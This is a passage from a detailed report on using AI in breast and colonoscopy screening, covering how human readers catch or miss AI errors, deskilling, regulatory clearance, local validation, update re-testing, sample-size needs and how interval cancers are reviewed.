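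Claims that AI mainly helps junior staff warrant caution. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes studies in which junior radiologists consistently gained more sensitivity from AI than senior ones. A hospital should check whether such studies separated unaided skill from luck before deciding which of its staff need AI.

### Human second readers checking an AI

A French experiment published in January 2026 comes closer to the arrangement screening programmes are considering. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either an AI or one of five other radiologists, chosen at random. The second readers could see the areas the first reader had marked, and they made the final decision.

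| First reader | Sensitivity alone | Final sensitivity | Specificity alone | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Human | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

The second readers corrected many of the AI's false alarms but few of its missed cancers. They raised specificity by 8 percentage points and sensitivity by less than 2. When the first reader was human, second readers raised sensitivity by more than 6 points. The comparison is rough because the figures for first readers alone cover all the women, while the final figures cover only those assigned to each arrangement.

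The second readers were better at correcting an AI's error than a human's, with about twice the odds of reaching the right decision. This was mainly because they dismissed the AI's false alarms. They dismissed 63% of false marks on large, benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on benign masses.

The second readers found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first readers missed, counting each reading separately and combining both kinds of first reader. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly flagged, and all 13 flags came from the AI. Closer scrutiny of the AI therefore also led readers to reject some of its correct findings, as happened in the London arbitration study.

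One of the researchers works for Hera-MI, which makes the software. The high share of women with cancer may have made the readers more alert than they would be in ordinary screening.

### Loss of skill after using AI

Clinicians can check an AI only if they can still interpret images without it. The main evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, where AI software can mark possible growths while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera.

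In 2025, Budzyn and colleagues studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, comparing those done before their clinics introduced it with those done after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a later commentary, also urges caution in interpreting the result.

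A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
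|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. After the AI was gone, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its rate at the start. This does not rule out a loss of skill, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp. Some inexperienced doctors also performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, and all of them had gained experience by then, which could hide a loss.

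Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference between the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unaided colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. But breast screening would resemble the Polish clinics, because readers would use AI for most women and read without it when the software could not process the images.

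Learning with AI may not harm trainees. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that, among six doctors later working independently, those who had trained with AI performed better-quality colonoscopies. With so few doctors, individual differences could explain much of the result.

### What might help clinicians catch errors

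After the 2023 mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested showing users the probability behind each output and teaching them how the system produces its results. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that he also wanted users to feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment did not test these remedies, and later evidence for them is mixed.

#### Reading before seeing the AI

If clinicians read the images before seeing the AI's output, it cannot influence their initial opinion. Germany's PRAIM study used this approach in its safety net. In part of a study by Agarwal and colleagues, 35 radiologists assessed each case before seeing the AI's prediction. The researchers found no evidence that the order of the readings affected diagnostic quality, although the group may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

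Clinicians who read a scan before seeing the AI's output can still abandon a correct opinion. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms unaided, then reassessed them with AI. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI. Recording both readings at least shows which opinions changed, and the record may also affect how jurors view a missed cancer.

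#### Showing confidence and error rates

When Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists the AI's probabilities, the uncertain ones made the radiologists' decisions worse. Hiding uncertain predictions might therefore work better than labelling them as uncertain. Technology Networks reports that researchers are still studying when to show AI support in mammography and how to identify cases where the AI's confidence is low.

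General warnings about accuracy may not be enough either. The French second readers received the AI's expected accuracy and a one-page summary of its common failures, but still accepted most of its false marks on benign masses. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

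More evidence supports telling readers whether the opinion they are checking came from a human or an AI. The French second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew this and in 13.6% when they did not.

#### Explanations and training

Explanations are meant to help clinicians spot faulty reasoning by showing why the AI flagged an area. However, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* says that explanations still have to show a measurable benefit in real clinical work. A convincing explanation of a wrong output could also make automation bias worse.

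Yu and colleagues' radiologists had seen examples of the AI's predictions before the experiment, but its errors still reduced their accuracy. The French second readers practised on ten cases and received no feedback during the study. More demanding training would deliberately include AI errors among the practice cases and tell readers immediately which ones they had missed. None of these experiments tested whether such training would help.

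#### Workload and accountability

None of the experiments varied how many cases radiologists had to read, so the argument for workload limits rests mainly on common sense. Checking an AI takes time, and in the study by Agarwal and colleagues, its predictions slowed radiologists by about 4%. A hospital that raises its reading targets when it introduces AI could leave its clinicians too little time to catch errors.

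Agarwal and colleagues also offered some radiologists financial incentives for accuracy, which made no significant difference. Having to explain a missed cancer to a patient is a stronger form of accountability than losing a bonus, but the result suggests that trying harder may not be enough. However hard they try, radiologists cannot correct for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own if they don't know how large it is.

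### Does a human check add value at all?

Some doctors and investors argue that human oversight will soon make care worse. In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla. It argues that AI alone will probably outperform both physicians and physicians using AI at five cognitive tasks: obtaining medical information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic diseases.

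The argument has two steps. First, AI already matches or exceeds physicians at these tasks, and the gap will widen as the software improves and physicians lose skills. Second, once AI is consistently better than humans working alone, people who try to correct it will overturn more right answers than wrong ones. According to the piece, autonomous AI will be ready for some real medical work by 2030.

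Two of its authors have commercial interests in the subject. Advisory Board (2026) identifies Vinod Khosla as a venture capitalist and Neal Khosla as the chief executive of Curai Health, a company that offers online care using AI. Emanuel is a bioethicist and former White House health adviser. The commercial interests are a reason to look for support from researchers without them, though they do not make the argument wrong.

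John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" because healthcare is delivered to people (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He also argued that medicine is more than a collection of tasks, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. These are reasons to keep physicians involved in care, but they do not show that physicians can catch an AI's errors.

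*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) raises a stronger objection: most studies comparing AI with physicians use simulated cases and tidy written histories, so they do not establish that AI is safe or effective in real care. Ranji also urges caution in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, based on medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement.

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can outperform humans with access to the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, but says that the studies showing this do not capture the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

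Reading images is not among the five tasks, so the *JAMA* argument does not apply directly to cancer screening. The argument's second step also depends on the AI being consistently better than humans. The AI in the French experiment was not consistently better, and the second readers improved both its sensitivity and specificity.

Agarwal and colleagues provide the best evidence in radiology for the *JAMA* position, but support only part of it. Their results favour giving most cases to either the AI or a radiologist alone, because radiologists who saw the AI's predictions used them badly. Yet an ideal combination of human and AI judgement would have had an area under the curve of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked, also reduced radiologists' error by 4%. Radiologists therefore had something useful to add, even if the experiment's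 way of combining the two opinions wasted it.

### The moral crumple zone

If clinicians rarely catch the AI's errors, requiring a human check may mainly provide someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

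One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press at first blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the gauge the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored repeated problems with the filters. Elish argues that the focus on the operators hid the decisions of designers, managers and regulators, without claiming that the operators made no mistakes.

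A radiologist usually has more control than those operators did, because they can examine the same images as the AI and reach their own conclusion. But other people choose the software, set its operating point and decide how much time the radiologist has for each case. Suppose a hospital tests its readers and finds that they catch fewer than four in ten of the cancers the AI misses, just as the French second readers caught fewer than four in ten of first readers' misses overall. If the hospital still relies on these readers as the only safeguard and then blames one of them for the next missed cancer, that reader is in a moral crumple zone.

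## What should be checked before an AI takes part in diagnosis?

Before an AI affects anyone's care, a hospital needs to know how many errors to expect, because clinicians may catch only some of them. Regulators assess a product before it goes on sale, but they usually do not test it on the hospital's own scanners or in its workflow. The hospital has to do that itself, and it has too few patients to answer some questions.

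### What regulatory clearance establishes

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that interprets medical images. Most diagnostic AI reaches the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices can use the De Novo route. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

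Some clinical software is exempt from device regulation, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains where the boundary lies. Under a law Congress passed in 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works from medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
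- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Cancer-detection AI does not meet the image criterion for avoiding device requirements. In its text of 29 January, the FDA (2026) counts pathology and skin images as medical images, along with X-rays and CT scans. Software that drafts a summary and a diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's written findings can avoid device requirements if a clinician reviews and finalises the draft. If the same software also analyses the image, the requirements apply.

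The FDA also treats the output of a legally marketed detection system, such as the number of marks on a scan, as medical information. A hospital could therefore add a program that combines those marks with the patient's history to make a recommendation. If that program met the other criteria, no regulator would have reviewed it. This is a reason to check every layer of software between the image and the clinician. The boundary between regulated and unregulated software has not moved far, however. The law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the guidance is not a "fundamental deregulatory shift".

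In the European Union, a device needs a CE mark. Software that informs diagnosis generally falls into Class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must examine the manufacturer's evidence and quality system. Great Britain has its own mark, UKCA, but also accepts many devices with the CE mark.

Clearance and marking apply to an intended use, meaning the patients, images and purpose for which the manufacturer intends the software. A regulator's assessment of software as an aid to radiologists does not show that the software can replace them.

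The patients in the manufacturer's tests may also differ from the hospital's patients. The FDA "does not require diverse datasets for validation", according to Derek Nguyen of Duke University, quoted in Health Imaging's *Age, race and density status influence AI performance on mammogram reads*. In his study of an FDA-approved mammography AI, patients' race and age influenced how often the software raised false alarms, according to Healthcare in Europe.

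Image quality also matters. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined seven features of how staff take mammograms, including the machine version, X-ray exposure and compression force. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports that these features affected how well both the software and the radiologists performed.

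The Epic Sepsis Model shows what can happen when hospitals skip independent testing. Hundreds of US hospitals had access through their electronic records to this warning score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all stays. Its area under the curve was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 its developer reported. Any large hospital could have run the same test on its own records before turning on the alerts.

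### A local check in six steps

The steps below go from paperwork to live use, so that most problems come to light before the AI can affect a patient.

#### Match the intended use

The hospital compares the patients' ages, type of image, scanner models and role for the AI in the manufacturer's intended-use statement with those in its own plan. This comparison needs no patient data and can rule out a product immediately.

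A service should also check how many patients the AI cannot assess, because they will need a different pathway. Google's mammography system cannot process women with breast implants, or examinations with more or fewer than the standard four images. In Aberdeen's GEMINI study, the Mia system did not read 1,260 examinations, about one in ten of those it received, because they fell outside its criteria. De Vries and colleagues note that the benefits they measured do not apply to these women, so the gain across everyone who attends would be smaller. A service that replaces its second readers with AI must therefore keep enough of them to read the excluded women's examinations.

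#### Test on past local cases

The hospital should run the software on its own old images and compare the results with what happened to the patients. The images should come from consecutive patients, or a random sample, and be old enough for missed cancers to have appeared. The developer should not have trained the software on these images and should not have access to the outcomes.

Kelly and colleagues ran such a test at five NHS breast screening services. Many of them work for Google, and their study, like the London arbitration study, is part of the AIMS research programme. They selected 25,000 women from each service, most of them screened in 2016, and replaced any whose images Google had already used for training or testing. After exclusions, 115,973 women remained. Within 39 months, 2,001 of them had a cancer diagnosis: 876 at that screen, 336 between screens and 789 at the next round.

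The AI correctly flagged 9.33 women with cancer per 1,000 screened, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. It also flagged more women overall, 6.5% against 5.5%. These averages conceal large differences:

| | Flagged by the AI | Flagged by the first reader |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Women at their first screen | 7.1% | 11.8% |

At a woman's first screen, neither the AI nor the human had earlier images to compare, which gave the AI an advantage. It would have reduced false alarms in this group but flagged more of the women who came back for later screens.

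The scanner also affected how often the AI flagged women. It flagged 10.9% of those imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on the older Hologic model. A service that had tested the software only on the older machine would have badly underestimated the number of flags after switching to the newer one.

Testing an AI on past cases can reveal cancers it misses and groups of patients for whom it works poorly, but the records may be incomplete. Kelly and colleagues had to add known interval cancers because local databases did not contain them all. They also excluded women with no follow-up, which may have removed some who had difficulty attending screening.

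#### Set the operating point

The manufacturer's default operating point may be unusable, even in a product with a CE mark. In an earlier Aberdeen study, published in 2023, de Vries and colleagues ran an older version of Mia on 55,916 screens from 2016 to 2019. At the default setting, the software flagged 47.7% of the women. Its developer had not previously evaluated it on images from the model of mammography machine used there.

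The team checked the AI's flag rate month by month and found a sudden increase on four machines. The dates differed, but each increase coincided with an upgrade to that machine's own software. At a provisional local setting, the monthly flag rate rose from between 8% and 13% before the upgrades to between 24% and 39% afterwards. The AI had not changed, and the first human reader's recall rate stayed below 10%.

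The developer then set separate operating points for images taken before and after the upgrade. On the 45,444 screens not used for this adjustment, the new settings reduced the flag rate from 48.3% to 13.0%. The AI flagged 16,033 fewer women, but also 21 fewer of the 303 screen-detected cancers. It still flagged more than twice as many women as the first reader, who flagged 5.4%.

The hospital should choose the operating point with the developer, then test it on cases that were not used to choose it. Otherwise, the operating point may fit chance features of the sample and seem to perform better than it does.

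#### Run the AI in silent mode

The hospital can run the AI in silent mode, where its results do not affect anyone's care, to check whether today's images reach it and how it scores them. Tests on old images cannot show either of these things.

The live part of the AIMS companion study covered 9,266 examinations at 12 London sites in late 2023 and early 2024. The median time from the examination to the AI's result was under 18 minutes, compared with about two days for the first human reading. The connection worked, but the researchers had set the AI's operating points from data about eight years old, and these produced too many flags.

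Kelly and colleagues set two limits in advance. The AI's flag rate could be no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's, and the predicted number of arbitrations had to be less than 2.5 times the usual number. After they adjusted the operating points, one service just met the flag-rate limit, but at the other the AI's rate was still more than 5 percentage points above the first reader's. Local calibration may therefore take more than one attempt, and a service should allow time for further adjustments before launch.

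The researchers identified several possible causes of the change since 2016, including newer machines, human readers who now raised fewer false alarms, and a different mix of women. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), an account by two Google employees, presents the discovery of this shift as a benefit of the live test. This is reasonable because nobody was recalled unnecessarily as a result, but the shift also means that strong results on 2016 images did not guarantee a workable setting in 2023.

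Running the AI live can also expose faults outside the model. In GEMINI, the images of 4,992 women, or 29.1%, never reached the AI because old software logged mammographers out after 30 minutes of inactivity. In the London services, the national screening software could not record an AI's result automatically, and it required a reason for each recall, which the AI did not supply. Eight of the nine services that the AIMS researchers interviewed still used paper to manage the reading process.

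Running an AI in silent mode reveals little about the cancers it misses unless the run is long. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) describes eight months of silent running in South Birmingham, during which human readers recalled 416 women, 78 of whom had breast cancer. That is enough to see which kinds of visible cancer the AI tends to miss, but not to measure its accuracy precisely. Silent mode also cannot show how clinicians will respond to the AI's output, since they never see it.

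#### Release in stages

The AI should first affect care at one site, in a role where its mistakes are easiest to contain, such as an extra reader. Ng and colleagues describe a rollout in Hungary that followed this approach.

To see how the AI changes human decisions, the hospital should record each reader's opinion before and after they see the AI's result, where the workflow allows it, and compare workload and recalls with the period before the launch. It should also write down the conditions for expanding to another site before the first site starts using the software, because a disappointing result is harder to act on once staff have reorganised their rotas around it.

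#### Name who can stop it

One named person on each shift needs the authority to switch the AI off without first getting the manufacturer's agreement. That person also needs to know what counts as a reason to do so.

Suppose a service screens 500 women a week and the AI normally flags 7% of them. Chance alone would make the weekly rate vary between about 5% and 9%. A threefold jump like the one in Aberdeen would be obvious within a week, but confirming a rise of one percentage point would take about 2,500 screens, or five weeks. The service might stop the AI immediately if the weekly rate doubles, and investigate if it stays slightly high for a month. A sudden fall deserves the same attention as a rise, because it may mean the AI has begun to miss cancers.

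A service should also check that it could practically stop using the AI. In a simulation by Kelly and colleagues, replacing the second reader with AI cut initial human readings at five services from 249,916 to 133,943. Turning the AI off would have increased the remaining human workload by 87%. A service that has already let its second readers go can stop using the AI only by delaying results or relying on one reader.

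### Hazard logs, audits and accreditation

Two NHS standards in England require a written account of how digital systems could harm patients. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. Each organisation must have a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing such risks.

The officer oversees a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how likely and how serious each problem is, and what the organisation will do about it. The clinical safety case is the argument, based on the log and the test results, that the remaining risk is acceptable. A hospital cannot rely on the manufacturer's safety case alone, because many hazards arise from the way the hospital connects and uses the product.

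An AI second reader might have entries like these, two of which reflect problems that occurred in Aberdeen:

| Hazard | Possible cause | Possible harm | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI suddenly flags far more women | A software upgrade on the mammography machine | Unnecessary recalls and rushed arbitration | Hold the upgrade until staff have tested the AI on the new images |
| A woman has only one reading | Her images never reach the AI | A missed cancer | Block the result until the system has two opinions |
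| The AI reads an unsuitable examination | Staff have not recorded an implant | False reassurance | Check eligibility automatically and let the human reader reject the AI's result |

De Vries and colleagues used a control of this kind during GEMINI, when the service paused all hardware and software changes to its mammography machines. The manufacturer recommended recalibrating the AI before the study, but the team lacked the time and approvals, so it used operating points from the earlier work. The AI flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% before.

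The medical algorithmic audit, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a way to look for problems that no one has thought to include in a hazard log. The auditors define the AI's intended use and map the steps from the patient to the final decision. They gather documents about the model and its data, and list how each step could fail and what the consequences would be. They then test the software by examining its individual errors, comparing its results across groups of patients, and altering images to see whether the output changes. Finally, they decide whether the risks are acceptable and what would reduce them.

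An audit of an AI for detecting hip fractures shows why individual errors matter. The software was highly accurate overall but made more mistakes on abnormal bones, such as those affected by Paget's disease. Its decision threshold also performed very differently at a new hospital. In breast screening, an auditor could review every cancer the AI missed in the test on past cases and check whether several were near a surgical scar or at the edge of the image. A few similar misses can justify a safeguard even when there are too few to estimate an error rate reliably.

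The American College of Radiology runs voluntary programmes for imaging departments that use AI. Its ARCH-AI programme recognises facilities that have a governance group, keep an inventory of their AI products, test them before use and monitor them afterwards. The college's Assess-AI registry compares AI outputs with radiologists' reports and lets facilities see how their results differ from others'. A third programme, Transparent-AI, invites manufacturers to publish details of how they trained and tested their products, which helps hospitals match a product to its intended use.

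Recognition shows that a department has a process for checking AI, but not that any particular product is accurate there. If the registry uses the radiologist's report as the reference, a cancer that both the radiologist and the AI missed will appear as agreement until someone links the record to a later diagnosis.

### Re-testing after an update

An update can improve the software on average and still make it miss cancers it used to flag. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations, which included 737 screen-detected and 200 interval cancers.

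| Given the top score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Screen-detected cancers | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 25.2% | 31.4% |

The newer version gave the top score to 58 screen-detected cancers that had previously scored lower, but it gave a lower score to 11 others that had previously received the top score. Both radiologists had rated three of those 11 as at least moderately suspicious. Ten of the 11 were invasive, and six of those ten were grade 3, the most abnormal-looking grade. Among the interval cancers, 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it, so the percentages were nearly identical even though 47 women's results changed.

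In a programme that sends only women with the top score to a second radiologist, as MASAI did, the cancers that lost the top score would have gone to one reader instead of two. That reader might still have found them. The update would also have added 642 examinations to the double-reading list. This is a small change in a sample of this size, but the service would need staff to read them.

A hospital can prepare by keeping a fixed set of past examinations that includes all its known cancers, and running every new version of the AI on it before release. Comparing the results woman by woman is more informative than comparing two totals, because both versions process the same images. If the Norwegian pattern held in a set of 139 screen-detected cancers, about 11 would gain the top score and two would lose it. The hospital could reasonably conclude that the update was an improvement, but would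 learn little about the kind of cancer the new version was more likely to miss. The hospital also needs to add new images to the set whenever it replaces a scanner.

#### Change plans that regulators approve in advance

Manufacturers can make some updates without a new submission if the FDA has already accepted a plan for them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) allows manufacturers to submit this plan with their original application. The plan describes each change, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce it, and its likely effect on safety and effectiveness. This option is available for all three US routes to market.

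For example, a plan might let a manufacturer retrain its software on images from a new scanner, as long as sensitivity on a fixed test set did not fall below a stated limit. A hospital that had bought the scanner would then get the correction sooner. But the test set would still be the manufacturer's, and meeting an overall limit would not rule out losses like the 11 in Norway.

The hospital therefore still needs to re-test the AI locally even if the FDA has accepted a plan. Its contract should require notice of each new version and let the hospital stay on the old version while testing it. Changes on the hospital's side also need testing, because the upgrade that tripled Aberdeen's flag rate came from the scanner's maker and would not have appeared in any plan for the AI.

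### Which checks need pooled data?

The number of cancers in a test limits how precisely it can measure sensitivity. To estimate a percentage p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the approximate number of cases needed is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, or about 139 cancers. At 8 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, the hospital would need about 17,400 screens. The flag rate is much easier to measure because every woman screened counts towards it. With 1,000 screens, a hospital can estimate a flag rate of 10% to within about 2 percentage points.

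The table applies the same formula to other questions. The cancer rate in the third row comes from the AIMS companion study, and the rate in the fourth row comes from English screening data.

| What the hospital wants to know | Expected value | Margin | Cancers needed | Screens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 10% | 2 points | None | 1,000 |
| Sensitivity for screen-detected cancers | 90% | 5 points | 139 | 17,400 |
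| Sensitivity including interval and next-round cancers | 54% | 5 points | 382 | 22,100 |
| Sensitivity for interval cancers alone | 25% | 5 points | 289 | 96,300 |
| Sensitivity for screen-detected cancers in a group making up 5% of women | 90% | 5 points | 139 | 348,000 |

A test on 1,000 screens would include only about eight cancers. Even if the AI flagged all eight, its true sensitivity could be as low as 63%. A hospital should therefore not take a perfect score in a test this small as evidence that the software rarely misses cancer.

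Any hospital can check the AI's intended use, its data connection, the share of examinations it rejects and its flag rate on each scanner. The hospital can also review individual errors and rehearse switching the software off. These checks would have exposed the problems in Aberdeen and London, and none requires years of follow-up.

A hospital's size determines whether it can measure the AI's sensitivity for screen-detected cancers. Aberdeen screened 17,421 women in just over seven months in 2023, so a service that large would need less than a year of past images, if the AI could process nearly all of them. A hospital with 5,000 screens a year would need about three and a half years of images, probably from more than one scanner.

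Measuring sensitivity for interval cancers generally requires pooled data, as does any comparison between small groups of patients. Even the AIMS companion study had only 21 women with cancer in its mixed-ethnicity group, too few to tell whether the AI was worse for them than the first reader. Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing each group properly would take 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. That number of examinations looks too low, because at the rate in their own study, about 7.6 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, finding that many cancers would take roughly 20,000 to 26,000.

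A national programme or registry is better placed to collect these cases and to follow up women whose cancers are found at another hospital. It can do so only if services record the relevant details, and Kelly and colleagues found NHS ethnicity data were often inconsistent or missing. The pooled records also need to identify the site, the scanner, and the versions of the scanner's software and the AI. If one service's flag rate is 5% and another's is 15%, the average of 10% could look normal even though both need their operating points changed.

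## How is a missed cancer investigated when an AI read the image?

Even with a carefully tested AI, some women will develop cancer after a screen that it helped to read as negative. The service then has to find out whether the cancer was visible on the images and, if so, why nobody acted on it. The NHS breast programme in England already has a review procedure, designed for human readers.

### The existing review

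About 6,000 women a year in England develop an interval cancer, according to *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2020). A lead in each screening service identifies these cancers and organises the reviews. The interval-cancer guidance, *Breast screening*, requires at least two reviewers to examine the old mammograms independently and record anything suspicious. They then open the mammograms taken at diagnosis to check whether any suspicious area matches the site of the cancer. The review leads to one of four classifications.

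| Category | What the reviewers found | What the service does |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory | Nothing that called for a recall | Shares the result if the woman wants it |
| Satisfactory with learning points | A sign that was hard to see, which not all readers would have recalled | Shares the result if the woman wants it, and may use the case for teaching |
| Unsatisfactory | An obvious cancer that every reviewer would have recalled | Applies the duty of candour and records a safety incident |
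| Unclassifiable | No images from the diagnosis, or an earlier recall for the same breast | Reviews the earlier assessment, if there was one |

If the reviewers disagree about whether a cancer was obvious, the case goes into the "learning points" category. This protects readers from blame over borderline images, but it also lets one lenient reviewer keep a case out of the incident system. The 2020 guidance reported that services varied in how they classified cases.

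*Interval cancers and applying duty of candour* (2025) sets out the rules for telling patients. The clinic that diagnoses the cancer gives the woman a leaflet about the review and should not comment on her old mammograms until the review is complete. Any woman can ask for the result. If the duty of candour applies, the service must write to her and offer the result, but the letter must not reveal the finding, so she can choose whether to hear it. A specialist nurse and a clinician hold the meeting to discuss the result, and the original readers cannot lead it. The clinician should discuss openly whether screening could have found the cancer earlier.

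If the woman prefers to talk to her own surgeon, the screening service must send the surgeon the review category and a description of any abnormality, but it need not send the AI's output. She could therefore get an accurate account of the review without learning that software had flagged her cancer. A service that uses AI should decide in advance to tell women about such flags and to explain how many turn out to be false.

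### Hindsight bias

English reviewers are only partly blinded, because they know that every woman whose mammograms they review developed cancer. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) describes a pilot study in which reviewers who knew this classed some interval cancers as suspicious more often than reviewers who came across the same images during routine reading. Hindsight may also change what reviewers see. *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists* (Schill, Gray and Brady, 2023) cites evidence that people see the contents of an image better once they have information about it.

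One remedy is to mix the old images with those of healthy women. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* (Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues, 2024), five radiologists read such a mixture without knowing the outcomes. At least two of them scored 39 of the 91 women whose cancer was found in the next screening round (43%) high enough for a consensus discussion, but also 43 of 90 healthy women (48%). The comparison is rough because, for the women with cancer, the researchers also required the suspicious area to match the cancer's location. Individual radiologists scored between 16 and 52 of the 91 women that high. When the five later discussed the cases while viewing the diagnostic images, they classed 17 of the 91 as false negatives.

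If a reviewer finds an old mammogram suspicious, that is weak evidence that the original reading was wrong unless the service knows how often the same reviewer finds healthy women's mammograms suspicious.

The AI's marks are another source of hindsight bias, because they show reviewers where to look. Reviewers could first read the images without the AI's output, then see what the original readers saw, including the AI's marks, and finally open the diagnostic images. Reviewers in the Swedish study *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* already had access to the original readers' comments and marks, so adding the AI's marks should be practical.

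### What the AI adds to the record

When two people read the images, investigators mainly need the images, the readers' opinions and any notes. An AI's contribution also depends on settings that may have changed since the screening. *When AI Comes To The Coroner’s Court* (2026), by the UK law firm Weightmans, advises healthcare providers that they may need to identify the product, the version in use at the time and the AI's influence on later decisions.

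| Record | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the AI and the scanner's software | Whether the service had tested this combination |
| Operating point on that date | Whether the score counted as a flag |
| Score | Whether the result was just below the cut-off or far below it |
| Marks on the images | Whether the AI pointed to the cancer or to healthy tissue |
| Times at which readers opened the AI's output and entered their opinions | Whether the output could have influenced them |
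| Who overruled the AI, and why | Whether there was a good reason, and whose training or workload to examine |

The service should also record any failure to process an image. Otherwise a missing result can look like a negative one.

Investigators can sometimes recover a lost AI score by running the same version of the software on the original images, if the manufacturer has kept that version. They cannot recover the order in which a reader opened the files or the reason an arbitrator dismissed a flag. These details are also the ones a service is most likely to lack, since the English rules do not require arbitrators to explain a decision not to recall.

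### One cancer, four histories

Suppose a 58-year-old woman finds a lump 14 months after a negative screen, and a clinic diagnoses invasive cancer. Two reviewers see a faint distortion at the site on her old mammograms, but only one would have recalled her. Her case is categorized as "satisfactory with learning points" in all of the following histories, although the causes and the people who should act differ. The AI at her service scores images from 0 to 100, and in the first three histories it acts as the second reader and flags scores of 60 or more.

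#### The AI flagged her and arbitrators dismissed the flag

Investigators should first check where the AI drew its box. If the box was on healthy tissue, it gave the arbitrators no useful warning, and investigators should examine the software's error. If the box was on the distortion, they should find out why the arbitrators rejected the warning. An earlier mammogram showing the same distortion would have been a good reason, but having to clear 60 flags in a rushed session would not justify the rejection.

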